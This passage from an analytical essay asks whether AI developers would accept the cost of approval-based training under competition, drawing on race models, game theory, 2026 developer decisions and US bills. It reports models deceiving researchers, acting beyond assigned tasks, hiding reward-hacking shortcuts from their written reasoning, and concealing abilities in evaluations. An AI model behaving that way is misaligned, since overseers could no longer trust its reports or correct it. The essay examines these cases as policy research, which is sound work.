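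With that many ratings, the agent trained on approval would probably improve faster at first. But more training wouldn't correct an overseer's consistent mistakes, so the agent trained on outcomes could overtake it as the budget grew. One comparison at a small budget therefore wouldn't show which agent would do better at a larger one.

As on the coding task, the comparison would also need a measure of quality that neither agent was trained on. For the van report, this could be the accuracy of its sales forecasts, checked a year later.

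## Whether developers would give up the safer design

If someone ran that comparison and the agent trained on approval came out worse or more expensive, its developer would have to decide whether to keep it while rivals sold something better. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an interview from his time at OpenAI, Christiano called competitive pressure, in some sense, "the only reason there's a problem". But he added that many people would use AI as soon as it was practical even if nobody forced them to hurry, because most people want nicer things next year. He guessed that without competition the problem might be a third as large. He thought developers could agree not to give in to the pressure, or researchers could make the safe design so good that nobody had to choose between safety and competitiveness.

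The argument that competition would push developers away from the safer design is roughly this. The safer design costs more or does worse work, and customers won't pay extra for it because most of the safety benefits other people. The careful developer loses business, and with it the money for its next model. A less careful rival takes its place, so the world ends up no safer. Even customers who worry about AI may have no better option. In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Christiano said that if nothing else gets work done as efficiently as AI, opting out might be a very hard coordination problem.

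Competition may not force developers to give up the safer design. Some customers pay for reliability, a developer may be far enough ahead to absorb the extra cost, rivals may also fear a disaster, and a government can require all developers to bear that cost.

### One developer's sum

A developer that considers only its own interests will adopt the safer design if

its share of the harm × the cut in the chance of harm × the size of the harm > the tax.

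Suppose the safer design costs a developer $5 billion in extra expenses and lost business, and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion loss by one percentage point. This avoids $100 billion in expected harm, but if the developer would bear only 1% of the loss, its share of that benefit is $1 billion. The developer therefore does better by rejecting the design, even though the expected harm avoided is twenty times the cost.

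The developer's share would have to reach 5% to cover the tax. That share depends partly on how much the company has to lose. A company worth $100 billion can bear at most 1% of a $10 trillion loss. If the disaster would wipe out a company worth $1 trillion, the same one-point cut in risk is worth $10 billion to its owners, or twice the tax. The most valuable developers therefore have the strongest selfish reasons to be careful, provided they believe the danger is real and the design would reduce it.

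A developer also bears a much larger share of the losses from failures its customers notice. If an agent invents prices for the van report, customers leave. If approval prevented $8 billion of such losses and the developer would have borne three-quarters of them, the developer would save $6 billion, enough to pay the tax even if it had no concern for the public. Competition therefore gives developers much stronger reasons to fix visible faults than to prevent rare disasters.

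This difference between private and public costs can even make partial progress on safety harmful. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society. Suppose a release would earn the developer $20 billion and bring $200 billion of benefits in all, with the same possible loss as before. The developer would lose $100 billion in a disaster, so it releases the system if the chance of disaster is below 20%. For society, the chance has to be below 2%. If partly successful approval cut the chance from 30% to 10%, the developer would release a system it would otherwise have withheld. Society would gain $200 billion but face an expected loss of $1 trillion.

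Guest and his co-authors recommend licensing, which would let a regulator block such a release. They also suggest that developers promise to redistribute profits above some very high level, so that they have less to gain from a risky release.

### How much safety a lead can buy

The adoption rule treats the tax as fixed, but in a race, how much a team loses by being cautious depends on how close its rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple model to show this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Subtracting s acts as an alignment tax because each unit of safety cancels out a unit of capability.

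A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing the race is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as

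s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5 and the lead stays the same, it chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

A developer can build its system from approved steps and stay ahead if the design sets it back by less than its lead. At the recent growth rate of computing capacity, a system that needs three times the compute is about nine months behind, so a developer with a lead of a few weeks would lose that lead by adopting the design.

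The model also has a version in which nobody knows how capable any team is. If the capabilities of n teams are spread evenly between 0 and μ, each team chooses a safety level of

μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the extra competitors raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. If μ is 4, which means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, five teams choose 0.8. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues suggested directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Making amplification or approval cheaper would reduce that advantage, even without any agreement between developers.

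*To regulate or not* (2019) separates two parts of the tax. Safe teams pay a cost that unsafe teams avoid, and they develop more slowly. If a race takes a safe team 100 rounds, an unsafe team that is 1.25 times as fast finishes in 80. A rich company can cover the cost out of its profits, but it needs a 20-round head start to make up for its slower development.

### Whether rivals would hold back too

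A developer might also keep the safer design because it expects its rivals to do the same. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that people are too quick to describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other will.

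In his example, humanity faces a 50% chance of extinction if you rush to build superintelligence, 60% if your competitor does so first, and perhaps 10% if neither of you rushes. The table gives your expected value under two added assumptions. The first is that a surviving world is worth 100 to you if your side leads it, 50 if your competitor does, and 75 if you share it. The second is that if both sides rush, each is equally likely to be first.

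| | Competitor holds back | Competitor rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 67.5 | 20 |
| You rush | 50 | 35 |

A developer does better by matching its competitor, whether the competitor holds back or rushes. Either pattern can last, so each developer's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do.

The result depends on how much safer the slower approach is. If the chance of extinction were still 40% when neither side rushed, the payoff from both holding back would fall from 67.5 to 45. Rushing would then be better whatever the competitor did, and the race would become a prisoner's dilemma. Developers would therefore find it easier to hold back together if they were confident that the safer design worked. Carlsmith warns that a developer who doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway.

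*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the catastrophe would hurt each side whether it goes first or lets the other go first, so making the catastrophe worse does nothing to discourage racing. That reasoning is persuasive if somebody is certain to go ahead, but much less persuasive if both sides can hold back, as in Carlsmith's example.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or pace themselves, with the leader pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. If the danger is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. So profit-seeking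 firms can sometimes restrain themselves without government intervention, though mainly when the danger to their own profits is large.

Restraint is harder to sustain in this model when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information had the opposite effect. With two teams, μ equal to 2 and enmity of 1, their model gives no chance of disaster when the teams know nothing about capabilities and a 42% chance when they know everything. Those teams choose only once, so they can use the information only to see when a rival is close. Firms that can react to each other can also use it to respond when a rival abandons restraint. But a rival can test a finished agent without learning whether an overseer approved each step in training, so a developer could drop the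 safer design without anyone noticing.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three labs. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. It counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, and arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are tied.

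A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the accumulated danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% = about 8.3%.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits (0.25%), κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. An accumulated danger of 100% corresponds to a 63% probability of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three labs, none would lose the prize by delaying, and each would count the whole danger. They would then accept a month's delay in return for a reduction of just 0.25% in the accumulated danger.

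| | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 69 months | 6% |
| The rule can delay them by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |

If only one lab slows to the pace the common rule would set, its rivals reduce the share of compute they spend on this research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop in risk is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

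These figures depend on assumptions and aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. But when he lowered the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race to 25%, a common rule still reduced it to about 4%. The labs in Gan's model choose a speed, not a way of training, so his results apply to approval only to the extent that it slows a developer down.

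### What developers did in 2026

No major developer is known to have had to choose between approval-only training and training on outcomes. The cases below don't test that exact choice, but they provide some evidence of what developers will give up for safety.

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the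 company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

This was a real sacrifice, but customers also don't want an agent that lies and opens apps without permission, and OpenAI would have suffered much of the harm from those faults. The delay was also short, and OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) records the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the new model roughly tied with Anthropic's best on its index of capabilities. A company that accepts a delay of a few weeks when it can keep its position might still refuse to fall a year behind.

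Google has given up a way of making its models look better behaved. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cited this as an example of why it doesn't penalize written reasoning. The policy protects Google's ability to see what a model is doing, as OpenAI's research on monitoring recommended. Google probably loses little by following it, though, since the penalty mostly taught the model not to mention shortcuts. The policy also still allows Google to train its agents on outcomes.

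Microsoft has come closer to accepting a limit on performance, but so far only in a draft. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the company's draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The limit will be harder to keep if a rival's agent finishes tasks that Microsoft's has to abandon.

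Some former employees think AI companies take too many risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Former employees saw decisions that outsiders didn't, but people who leave in protest aren't a random sample of the staff, so their accounts are better evidence that serious disputes exist than of how often the companies put safety second.

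Developers have also allowed for competition in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic reserved a similar right in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, reasoning that it would then add little to the risk. It said it would also acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

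The adoption rule explains why such clauses attract developers. Once a rival has created the danger, a developer's own safeguards prevent less harm but cost as much as before. The promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival limits the damage, but not by much if the rival is reckless. A company whose safeguards rate 80 out of 100 could drop to 31 and still keep that promise if its rival's rated 30. Developers would be especially likely to drop approval for this reason if it cost a lot and rivals had already released agents trained on outcomes.

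### Two forecasts from 2022

In a December 2022 discussion of how companies would behave, Christiano told Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, that he expected alignment to receive between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If the risks were significant but fairly subtle, he expected concern about them to delay AI by three to six months. In the typical case where things were going badly, he expected a delay of one to two years.

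Alfour thought alignment would receive only 1% to 5%. He also expected much of the money to achieve little, because funders have trouble recognizing useful research and companies may spend it to look responsible. But he agreed with Christiano about the likely delay, and attributed much of it to the leading companies' worry about the risks at the time.

Nobody can settle the disagreement over spending, because companies don't report alignment budgets under a common definition. OpenAI's monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, or about 17% of the combined total. That share is within Christiano's range, but it covers only the work OpenAI monitors. Alfour might also object that monitoring a model isn't the same as aligning it.

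The delays that outsiders can see are much shorter than either man expected. OpenAI replaced its shelved model within two months. Its stricter requirements may have caused other delays that were not made public. The forecasts also depended on how alarming the evidence turned out to be. Christiano expected companies to take notice of something much more frightening than the evidence available in 2022, such as a test in which an AI had a real chance of overpowering its overseers. Alfour doubted that bad behaviour in a laboratory would persuade them. GPT-6.1 Astra modestly supports Christiano's view, since bad behaviour in internal tests was enough to stop a release, although it didn't stop OpenAI from developing the next model.

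Many people at the companies want a longer delay to be possible. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs had asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Amodei called in September for developers to pace themselves, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view that no single lab could risk slowing down alone.

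### Rules that bind every developer

A developer can want a rule and still refuse to be the first to adopt the safer design. Suppose the $5 billion tax from the earlier example consists of $1 billion in direct costs and $4 billion in business lost to two equal rivals, $2 billion to each. Each developer that adopts the design cuts the chance of the $10 trillion loss by one percentage point, which is worth $1 billion to each of the three companies. The table shows the result for one company, compared with nobody adopting the design.

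| Who adopts the design | Direct cost | Business gained or lost | Share of avoided harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This developer alone | −$1bn | −$4bn | +$1bn | −$4bn |
| All three | −$1bn | none | +$3bn | +$2bn |
| Only its two rivals | none | +$4bn | +$2bn | +$6bn |

Each company is $2 billion better off if all three adopt the design, but it would gain even more if only the other two did. An enforced rule removes that incentive to skip the design, which a voluntary promise does not. The rule also makes the design cheaper for each company, because none loses customers to a domestic rival that skipped it.

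The agreement American companies have so far is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on speed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six firms agreed in September to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan used his model to estimate what would happen if such an agreement led every lab to raise the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would use some of the extra safety to race faster. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%.

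Amodei has called for binding rules, modelled on aviation, that would require technical testing of frontier models. In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would change developers' incentives in different ways.

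Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator approved only models with the safer design, a developer would weigh the design's extra cost against everything it could earn from the release, rather than against its small share of the avoided harm.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In the example, raising the developer's share of the harm from 1% to 5% would make its gain from the safer design equal to the full $5 billion tax, even if it acted alone. But a court can't collect more than a company has, so liability works better for moderate harms than for a loss of $10 trillion. The draft would also place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its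 measures would take 18 months to start.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. It would probably do the least to equalize the extra cost of the safer design across developers, although its regulator could block a dangerous model.

None of these measures would require anyone to train on approval. Testing and licensing would make developers of outcome-trained agents pay for safety only if the dangerous agents failed the tests. If an agent can hide its abilities in evaluations, as GPT-6 Astra could when pushed, its developer can keep the cheaper design and still get a licence. Evaluators inside the company would have a better chance of noticing the deception, because they could also examine how the company trained the agent.

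A national rule also doesn't cover foreign developers. If the example included a fourth company of the same size, in a country without the rule, and it took $2 billion of business from each of the other three, their gain of $2 billion each would disappear. The world would still avoid $300 billion of expected harm, but the three companies would have no selfish reason to support the rule. Foreign competition may put the same pressure on governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) suggests that the United States and China are unlikely to agree on common rules soon.

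Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international agreements, since governments exist partly to solve such problems. But he is still fairly pessimistic about it, and he thinks foreign competition limits how far it can go. Anthropic has proposed a global agreement to slow development, with a way to verify that competitors comply, as the Greek newspaper To Vima reported in June. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic thinks a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less.

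It would be easier to verify how much compute a company has than whether it trains only on approval. Advanced AI depends on large numbers of chips from a few suppliers, which Carlsmith considers an important source of leverage, and inspectors could use that leverage to check a company's compute. To check that it trains only on approval, they would need to see its training code and the overseer's ratings, because a small change to the code can pass later rewards back to earlier steps.
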